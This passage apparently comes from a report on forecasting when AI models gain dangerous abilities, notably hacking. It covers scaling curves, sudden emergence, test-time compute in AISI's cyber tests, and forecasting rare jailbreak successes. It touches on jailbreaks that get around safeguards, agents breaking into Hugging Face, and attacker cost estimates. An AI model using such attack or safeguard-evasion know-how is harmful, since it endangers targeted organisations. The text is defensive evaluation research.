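A developer that ran 100 such attacks before the second of these doublings would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing no successes. After that doubling, it would expect about 11 successes. If it had scored the steps separately, it would have seen the success rate per step rise from 60% to 80%, which is a large increase but from a rate already well above zero.

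The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that notices a mistake can go back and correct it, which raises its chance of completing the task. A missing skill may cause several steps to fail together, in which case success on the whole task jumps when the model acquires that skill.

With independent steps, a simple rule gives the effect of a doubling. The negative logarithm of the success rate on the whole task is the number of steps times the negative logarithm of the success rate on one step. If a doubling multiplies the second quantity by k, it multiplies the first by k as well, so

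success rate after the doubling = (success rate before)^k

A smaller k means a steeper curve. In the example, k is 0.89 when the error rate falls from 20% to 18%, and 0.44 when it falls from 40% to 20%.

This rule doesn't depend on the number of steps. As long as k stays the same at each doubling, a longer task needs more compute before its success rate starts to rise noticeably, but from a given success rate it improves no faster than a short one. Progress on long tasks looks more sudden partly because they are tested while their success rates are still near zero. A developer worried about a jump therefore needs to know how much the error on each step falls per doubling, which can be measured before the whole attack succeeds.

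### How steep measured curves are

We can calculate k from existing power-law fits, since it equals 2 raised to minus the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted power laws to the Pythia models' scores on school mathematics. With a single attempt at each problem, the exponent was about 0.12, which gives a k of 0.92. With 10,000 attempts, the exponent rose to about 0.38, which gives a k of 0.77.

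GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions, which gives a steeper curve. If that rise is spread evenly over the 3.75 doublings between them, k is about 0.52.

| Curve | k | From 1%, one doubling leads to | From 10%, one doubling leads to | Most that one doubling can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, one attempt | 0.92 | 1.4% | 12% | 3 points |
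| Ten steps, error 20% to 18% | 0.89 | 1.7% | 13% | 4 points |
| School mathematics, 10,000 attempts | 0.77 | 2.9% | 17% | 10 points |
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | 0.52 | 9% | 30% | 23 points |
| Ten steps, error 40% to 20% | 0.44 | 13% | 37% | 30 points |

One doubling does not take a model from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on any of these curves. Going from 1% to 90% would need a k of about 0.02. But a developer might reasonably set its capability threshold at a 10% success rate, since an attacker can try again. On the addition curve, one doubling takes a model from 1% to nearly 10%.

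The measured values could easily understate how steeply a dangerous ability rises. The mathematics figures are averages over many problems, and an average rises more gradually than the success rate on a single problem once the model starts to solve it. The addition figure comes from two points, and if most of the improvement happened within one of the doublings between them, the true curve was much steeper there. The row for a single attempt overstates the steepness, because it leaves out a floor in the fitted formula that would slow the improvement further.

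### Trends that turn around

A trend can also suggest that performance will fall when it will rise. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet with known odds, reveals how it turned out, and asks whether taking it was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds, but as models grew, their answers increasingly followed the outcome, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

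The follow-up paper *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* found more reversals like GPT-4's. It retested the contest's eleven winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute as the contest's models, and on six of the tasks, performance fell and then rose again. Five times the compute is a little over two doublings, so a developer that trusted the downward trend could soon have been wrong. A likely reason for the U shape is that medium-sized models have learned an easier task that resembles the real one, such as judging whether the bet paid off, and only larger models learn to tell the two apart.

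Wei and colleagues report a similar reversal on a test of truthfulness. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20% above chance on a multiple-choice version of the test.

The effect of a training method can also reverse as models get larger. In early experiments, fine-tuning models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. It helped only at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, roughly fourteen times what the 8-billion-parameter model used. A developer that had tried the method on its small models would have left it out of its forecast for the large one. Other researchers soon got the same instruction-following behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so the scale at which the method starts to help is not fixed.

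Overall performance can stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. At first the two trends cancelled out, so overall performance barely changed. It rose sharply once the easy questions began their final rise. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict where that would happen. A developer can do the same with little extra work by splitting up results it already has.

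These reversals make a falling or flat score poor evidence of safety. A developer could reasonably refuse to extrapolate a downward trend, and treat it as no better evidence than a series of zero scores, until the developer understands why larger models are failing.

### Why a model might learn something suddenly

One theory holds that models learn skills in discrete units. Barez and colleagues describe the quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), in which a model may acquire each unit abruptly. Some units are useful all the time and others only rarely, so models learn them at different points. As a result, the total loss falls smoothly even though each part of it drops suddenly.

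Suppose a model learns a skill only after seeing it a fixed number of times in its training text. Doubling the text would then let the model learn skills that occur as little as half as often as the rarest one it had already learned. Most skills would not change during that doubling, and a few would go from absent to present. Average scores would improve steadily, but forecasting any particular skill would require knowing how rare it is.

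Suppose also that an attack needs 100 such skills, which the model gains at an even pace over ten doublings. After nine doublings, the model has 90 of them and still fails at the attack every time. A test that scored each skill separately would give plenty of warning, but only if the testers knew which skills to test.

A second explanation for jumps is phase changes, short periods of training in which a model reorganises how it works. The best-studied example is the formation of induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. If a text contains "A B C", for example, the model predicts "C" when "A B" appears again. Barez and colleagues report that in the models where Olsson and colleagues first studied this, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which is one doubling. Over the same period, the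 models improved sharply at using earlier parts of a text, but their overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found an even clearer case, in which five series of Pythia checkpoints went from lacking an ability to having it in full within one doubling of training. After 1.07 billion tokens, having seen a random sequence before lowered the models' loss by only 0.02 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it lowered their loss by 9.7 nats. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

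Copying is a simple ability that appeared when Pythia's training was less than 1% complete. Breaking into a company's network takes many skills, so a model may not learn to do it as abruptly. But the phase-change account doesn't rule out sudden jumps in complex abilities or later in training.

The same account suggests that a model's internals may give some warning before an ability jumps. In grokking, a small model trained on a problem such as modular arithmetic memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, then quite suddenly solves them. Researchers who examined such models found that the mechanism behind the general solution had been growing gradually throughout the period of failure. Barez and colleagues caution that these experiments differ from language model training in many ways, and that nearly all the evidence for early warnings comes from looking back at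 finished runs.

Howe tried to predict the jump. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token, and in Pythia this component was already forming at 1.07 billion tokens, before copying appeared. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and other random choices in training. The component's formation time predicted when each model would learn to copy, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. The training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice. Without changing the rule, Howe then applied it to 20 new models trained in two other setups, and 19 of them learned to copy within the predicted interval.

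The warning sign gave false alarms in a different setting. Howe designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained on it ten models that could not learn to copy. All ten showed the sign. Combining the sign with an early trace of copying in the models' behaviour removed the false alarms, but designing that combination required knowing how copying works. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model comes to plan a cyberattack. Howe's results also come from one person's work on very small models, so they show little more than that such forecasts are possible in principle.

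### Chance in who learns what

Recent experiments suggest that a sudden jump can also depend partly on the random seed used in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds at each size, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful cluster rose gradually with size, but a plot of one model per size could show a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seeds. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

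Average accuracy can also dip when a smaller share of models succeeds. On a counting task, mean accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer models succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, replaced part of the upper layers with random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When a tenth of the data came from MMLU, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or higher. The split mostly reflects whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, so it is weaker evidence about deeper abilities than the addition experiment.

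Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such jumps within training runs. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. On a task that required continuing a repeated pattern, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. The successful models learned the task abruptly and at different points in training, though larger models tended to learn it earlier.

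To find the cause of the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns (which earlier words each part of the model draws on) from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 parts recovered most of the missing ability, which fits the idea that the earlier checkpoint lacked only one piece. This method doesn't provide an early warning, because it needs patterns from the later checkpoint. They also based most of their analysis on single questions, where a sudden change is easier to find than in an average over many.

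Chance probably matters less for some abilities than for others. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that abilities generally appear at similar stages across training runs with different random seeds, although some runs differ substantially.

If chance does matter, a doubling of compute changes the odds that a model has an ability. Suppose the odds are 20% at half the planned compute and 40% at the full amount, and that a developer trains one model at each. There is a 32% chance that the smaller model lacks the ability and the larger one has it. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly, even though the odds had only doubled. The developer could have estimated the 20% by training several smaller models with different seeds, which is feasible at low compute. Checkpoints of a single run can't be used for this, because they all share one seed.

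### How much protection a small step gives

Testing at every doubling of compute limits how much compute can be added past the danger point before the next test, but not how much capability the model gains. If capability rises steeply with compute, a single doubling may take a model from harmless to dangerous.

Smaller steps help a great deal when the curve is steep but smooth. In the ten-step attack example, the success rate went from 0.6% to 11% in one doubling. A test halfway through that doubling, at about 1.4 times the starting compute, would have shown a success rate of about 3.4%. That is three or four successes in 100 trials, compared with probably none at the starting compute, and it is enough to justify stopping to look more closely. The extra tests are best saved for the range of compute where the success rate on individual steps is climbing fast.

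For a true phase change, testing for the ability itself at smaller intervals would only show more precisely when it appeared. The developer would need an earlier warning sign, and the gap between the sign and the ability could be narrow. In Howe's experiments, the sign typically appeared when a model had done 84% of the training it needed to acquire the ability, which left a safety margin of only about 1.19 times. Tests at every doubling would land in that gap about a quarter of the time, so a developer would have to test about four times per doubling to be sure of catching it. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a breakthrough in training or elicitation could improve the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same moment, leaving no gap.

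Most of the evidence suggests that broad abilities, which combine many skills, improve gradually, while narrow abilities that depend on a single missing piece appear suddenly. A developer usually can't tell in advance which kind it is dealing with, but it can plan for a sudden jump by protecting each model as if it already had the abilities that one more doubling might bring. That means having the next level of security in place one test earlier than the fitted curve suggests.

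## Extrapolating over the compute a model uses while working

A model's success rate can also rise without further training if the model has more test-time compute, the compute it uses while working on a task. A developer that tests at every doubling of training compute will miss this if it gives the model the same small amount of test-time compute each time. Evaluators have therefore started to vary test-time compute too, and to ask whether results with small amounts predict results with large ones.

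### How ability depends on the budget

A tester has to stop a model at some point, and the score reflects only what the model has finished by then. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, showed how much the stopping point matters. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes how o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose by a constant amount with each doubling of test-time compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's charts, in which accuracy rises in much the same way with the compute used to train o1 to reason. OpenAI could therefore raise the score by increasing either kind of compute, while a user could increase only test-time compute.

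Older models stopped improving with extra compute much sooner. When researchers had Minerva, Google's mathematics model, answer each question many times and took its most common answer, its score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3%. The gains stopped before 100 answers per question, according to lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026).

A model can use extra compute for one long attempt, in which it can fix its mistakes, or for several shorter, independent attempts. Researchers call the first serial scaling and the second parallel scaling.

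Testing at many budgets is much cheaper than testing at many levels of training compute. The tester gives every run a large budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. Then

success rate at budget t = runs that first succeeded within t tokens / all runs

One set of runs at 50 million tokens also provides the results for 25 million, 12.5 million and so on, without any training. But all the points on the curve come from the same runs, so their random errors are correlated and a smooth curve is less reassuring than it looks. The curve also can't fall, even if a model finds the right answer and later abandons it.

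### The budget that safety frameworks leave open

In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop reasoning models, argues that safety frameworks have not adjusted to this. He says companies developed many of their frameworks around the time of ChatGPT, when they could reasonably describe a model's capabilities without mentioning a budget. GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10, but current models can do more with $10,000 than with $10, and still more with $10 million. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore holds only up to some budget, and Brown says the frameworks mostly don't specify one.

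Brown thinks it is no longer practical to keep increasing the compute budget until the model stops improving, because recent models, with suitable software around them, can go on improving for weeks on some benchmarks, and companies release new models too often to wait that long. He suggests testing up to a feasible budget and extrapolating the rest of the curve. He points to AISI's tests, in which performance rose gradually up to 100 million tokens instead of jumping. In a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he also proposes updating the frameworks to account for realistic use of large budgets.

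Brown gives an example of how reporting scores without the thinking budget can mislead even people who have no interest in safety. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its benchmark scores were only a few points above those of GPT-5.4, and many people doubted that it was much better. But GPT-5.4 had thought for longer to get its scores. Brown says the improvement was substantial at equal thinking time.

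Brown is mostly right about the frameworks, though he grants that some do better than others. The EU's code, for example, lets companies schedule tests by test-time compute, but each company still chooses how much to use. His projection is the weaker part of his case, because it works only if these curves keep their shape, and Brown said there had been little research on whether they do.

### AISI's hacking tests with Irregular

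The clearest evidence on hacking comes from tests by AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each organisation tested frontier models released by the end of November 2025 on part of its private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, a turn being one round of acting and receiving the result. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used software that compressed the model's earlier work during each attempt.

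Both older and newer models did better with more compute, but the newer ones gained more and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that testers typically allowed. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do those tasks.

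AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer had set its capability threshold at 10%, the choice of token budget would determine whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

AISI had enough runs to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them. It noted that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks.

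### The same question in other fields

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a larger AISI study that included software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They tested three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's data from ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens, and from five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with up to 100 million tokens.

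In the main experiment, each model ran every task five times without feedback and five times with software that told it whether each answer was right. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. The researchers compared the score at the largest budget with the score at the budget that other testers typically use. Where typical budgets varied, they used the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per doubling, points |
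|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench improved almost as fast as FrontierMath per doubling, as the last column shows. McFadyen and colleagues describe TerminalBench's extra gain as modest, which is true of the 1.3 points, but their largest budget was less than half a doubling above the typical one. The FrontierMath figure is the highest in the table but quite uncertain, because the researchers used only twelve problems and the gain varied by about 11 points either way between models.

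The researchers looked for plateaus by measuring how much each score rose over the last doubling of the budget. They called growth weak if it was less than one point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points per doubling. By that standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the short hacking tasks were still improving at the largest budget. Every model had levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving for longer.

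On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

A plateau is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks, because it depends on how the tester lets the model work. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when another model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. When models got no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of the runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, so the models seldom used their whole budget. Splitting the same total budget among ten separate attempts on HealthBench raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. A tester who tried only longer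 attempts would have concluded that more compute didn't help.

For most long tasks, splitting the budget helped much less. It raised the success rate by 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and by 6 on TerminalBench, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Newer models also tended to gain less from it, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, but someone developing a biological weapon has to do slow laboratory work to find out. Testing with a large budget and automatic feedback is therefore more realistic for hacking than for developing biological weapons.

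### Projecting one more doubling of tokens

If every doubling adds the same number of points, the simplest projection from a budget B is

score at 2B ≈ score at B + (score at B − score at B/2)

In AISI's example, the success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. Extending that straight line by one doubling, to 100 million tokens, gives about 35%, while a logistic curve through the same two points gives 40%. At 400 million tokens, three doublings past 50 million, the straight line gives 46% and the logistic curve 62%. As with training compute, the choice of curve matters much more over several doublings than over one.

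Task length helps explain why success rises smoothly, and when a projection from small budgets will fail. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Each increase in the budget therefore lets the agent complete somewhat longer tasks. Human experts would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would have seen no completed attacks and had no trend to extend, unless they also counted the steps completed.

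The budget also affects forecasts over time. The best models' time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months. A government that relied on tests at the smaller budget would underestimate both the current level and the rate of change. The 14-hour figure is based on few tasks, though, because AISI's collection has only six that take experts eight hours or more.

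More spending does not always help, even in security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored completed runs as if each had stopped at a lower budget. On Cybench, which tests hacking, success rose with both money and tokens. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks from the defender's side, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost, and agents that spent more did not necessarily do better. Often they ran more searches after they had already missed the key evidence. A developer that measured how quickly success rises with spending on one kind of security task and applied that slope to the other could be badly wrong.

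Researchers have started to test such projections. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) cites EdgeBench, which fits growth curves to families of tasks and checks whether the curves hold later in a run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models see the first 5% to 20% of an agent's run, which leaves between 2.3 and 4.3 doublings to the end, and forecast the agent's best score at later points. The paper compares these forecasts with the guess that the score will not improve, and reports separately on runs where that guess is right.

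AISI says it is developing its own methods for forecasting the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones, but it lists whether this can be done as an open question. Meanwhile, a developer can at least check its own projections against results it already has. It can predict the 50-million-token score from the results up to 25 million tokens, compare the prediction with the actual score, and only then project to 100 million.

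### What repeated attempts add

Parallel attempts are the one case where the curve follows from simple probability. If a model has a chance p of succeeding each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the formula gives about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. It counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it assumes that someone can recognise the success.

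The formula can give a wrong result when a tester applies it to an average over many tasks. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of succeeding at half the tasks and no chance at the rest. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 0.5%, and a tester who treats all tasks alike will put that figure into the formula.

| Attempts | True average success | Projection that treats all tasks alike |
|---|---|---|
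| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% |

The true average can never exceed 50%, because half the tasks are impossible for the model, but the projection rises to nearly 100%. A tester who checked the projection at 10 attempts would have found it almost perfectly accurate.

The same error appears, less starkly, whenever tasks differ in difficulty. The model quickly solves the tasks it has a good chance at, and the ones that remain are the hard ones, so further attempts add less and less. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that failure on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the condition for this. If the number of very hard problems follows a power law as p approaches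 zero, then for large k

average failure rate ≈ constant × k^(−α)

where α is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. Each doubling of attempts multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−α). With α = 0.5, it takes two doublings to halve the remaining failures.

A forecaster should therefore record successes for each task and estimate how difficulty varies across tasks. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) does this with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 that can describe a mixture of easy and difficult problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how accurately different methods forecast from few samples. It treats the results of 10,000 attempts at every problem as the truth, and gives each forecasting method only 10,000 attempts in total. With 100 problems, for example, a method would have 100 attempts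 at each and would have to extrapolate over between six and seven doublings to reach 10,000.

As with weak models that fail every task, failures alone can't show whether a task is impossible or just very hard. After 100 failures, the success rate could still be 1%, and then at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. For a safety test, assuming that every unsolved task is impossible is a worse mistake than treating all tasks alike, because it understates the danger rather than exaggerating it.

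### Failures that appear only among many users

A similar problem arises when a company releases a model to the public, because its testers may have tried only a few thousand prompts and its users will send billions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards, that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after perhaps a million attempts in real use. Going from a thousand attempts to a million takes about ten doublings.

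*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from a small sample. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, a prompt that produces a refusal may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by running the prompt many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's outputs.

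Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers forecast how bad the worst one will be as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that

−log Q(n) = A · n^(−c)

where A and c are positive numbers. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend to larger n. The assumption has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, though the theory also allows other shapes.

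Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in 100 million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the logarithm of that chance. If each further tenfold increase halves the logarithm again, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a one in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 has a one in 10 chance. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answer.

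Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution did so in 72%.

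Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were right three times out of four about when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

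The method has been used to extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as testers, but attackers who learn from failed attempts will send different ones. Because the method uses only the ten highest values, its forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method normally overpredicts failure, but can underpredict it when the test set contains no example of a rare kind of prompt that often makes the model fail.

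Another approach needs fewer samples but has a similar weakness. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often a small model misbehaves by mixing its outputs with those of a second model and extrapolating back to the first model alone. One reader objected that the two models might misbehave in different ways. If the second model tends to use one insult and the first another, the first model's insult will appear no more often in the mixture than in the first model's own outputs, and the estimate will be too low.

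Jones and colleagues forecast how often a model's safeguards fail, rather than what the model can do. A developer needs both forecasts, because a successful jailbreak gives an attacker little if the model lacks the knowledge to make a dangerous substance, but even a very rare failure could matter if the model has it.

### When a current model can preview its successor

Training compute and the compute a model uses while working are partly interchangeable. A developer could therefore run its current model with much more compute and use the result to predict what its next model will do with a small amount, instead of extrapolating from smaller models.

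AISI's horizons suggest that this can work for hacking. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million. The best current models reach roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million. So testing the weaker model with the large budget would have given advance warning of everything the stronger ones can do with the small budget, at least as measured by average task length. At a doubling every 4.7 months, better models alone would take about 13 months to raise the horizon from 2 hours to 14. Testing with twenty times the tokens therefore previews capabilities roughly a year ahead, or less if progress has sped up.

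But some users of the stronger models will also have large budgets. With 50 million tokens, these models reach a horizon of 14 hours, which the 4-hour result did not show. If the weaker model's horizon kept growing at the same rate per doubling, it would need about 400 million tokens to reach 14 hours. To learn what its next model will do for a well-funded attacker, a developer has to give the current model a larger budget than that attacker would use.

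The preview fails once the current model stops improving with more compute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on The Last Ones well short of the goal, so extending its curve would not have predicted that Mythos Preview would complete the attack seven months later. On every benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not reliably solve, but they did not use fewer tokens as consistently. Brown's remark about GPT-3 describes an extreme case, since GPT-3 would not have been a guide to today's agents however much compute it used while working.

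A preview is most likely to work when the current model already succeeds occasionally and can check its own results, because the next model may then mainly find the same solutions faster. It is least likely to work when the current model lacks knowledge or skill that more time won't supply. A success at a large budget is therefore strong evidence that the next model will be dangerous at a smaller budget, though AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks. A failure is much weaker evidence that the next model will be safe.

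Training forecasts, by contrast, can account for skills that only a larger model will learn, if smaller models show some sign of them, but they require several comparable models. A developer can use a large-budget test to find out whether a model can already do a task, and a training trend to estimate when models will do it reliably. If the two disagree, it would be unwise to rely on the more reassuring one.

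### Whether an attacker would pay for the compute

One objection to large-budget tests is that they measure a threat few people could carry out. If a model needs a fortune and several months to complete an attack, most criminals will do something else. The slow rise in scores partly supports this objection. In AISI's example, where each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points, going from 30% to 50% would take about 13 times the budget.

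These budgets are still small, however. AISI's runs at up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $1,200. A hacker who succeeds once in 100 attempts at $10 each pays about $1,000 per success, which is little compared with what a break-in at a large company could earn. AISI points out that the price per token is falling, so abilities that are too expensive today may soon be affordable. If the cost of an attack fell by a factor of three each year, a $100,000 attack would cost about $3,700 three years later.

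McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators need to test at both high and low budgets, because high-budget results show what well-resourced groups could achieve and low-budget results show what everyone else could. But some attackers can spend far more than any evaluator. A government's hacking unit could spend millions of dollars on one target, well beyond any budget in AISI's published tests. For that kind of attacker, a projection may be the only estimate available.

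The time that long runs take is a stronger objection than their cost. Brown himself expects this time to slow AI progress, and it slows attackers too. A model that generates 100 tokens a second needs more than a day to write 10 million tokens and almost four months to write a billion. An attacker can run many copies at once, but separate attempts added little on most of the long tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study, and each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. Agents that share what they find may avoid some of this delay, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face within days.

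A developer could reflect these differences by setting a separate budget for each threat, based on what the expected attacker could spend before the opportunity passed. It would test as close to that budget as it could afford, publish the curve with the rules for feedback and repeated attempts, and count the doublings between its largest test and the budget as part of the uncertainty. If the attacker had only $1,000 and a weekend, the developer might be able to test at the full budget and not need to extrapolate.

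## How weak tests and concealment bias the forecast

Every projection starts from measured scores, so errors in those scores carry over into the forecast. Random errors make the forecast less certain, and a developer can reduce them by running more tasks. But if a test consistently understates what models can do, running more tasks won't correct the error and will make the developer more confident in a wrong forecast.

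The error in the forecast depends on whether the tests understate ability by a constant proportion as models improve. Suppose a developer measures ability by the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, and the true length doubles with every doubling of training compute. One set of tests brings out half of every model's ability. Another brings out all of the weakest model's ability, but the share it brings out shrinks by a quarter with each doubling of compute.

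| Training compute | True ability | Tests that always show half | Tests that show a shrinking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of planned | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| One quarter | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| One half | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2.25 hours |
| Planned (projected) | 8 hours | 4 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Twice planned (projected) | 16 hours | 8 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Four times planned (projected) | 32 hours | 16 hours | 7.6 hours |

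If the danger begins at 8 hours, the planned model will be dangerous. A developer whose tests always show half of what a model can do expects the danger one doubling too late, whatever the threshold. If the tests show a shrinking share instead, the forecast is about two doublings late for an 8-hour threshold and three and a half for a 32-hour one. The tests with the shrinking share were more accurate in all three rounds, but they give the worse forecast because they underestimate the slope.

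A developer can correct a constant error by testing one old model exhaustively and shifting the whole curve by the difference. To detect a growing error, it has to test models of at least two sizes exhaustively. The slope can also be too steep if the developer improves its prompts and tools between rounds without retesting the older models.

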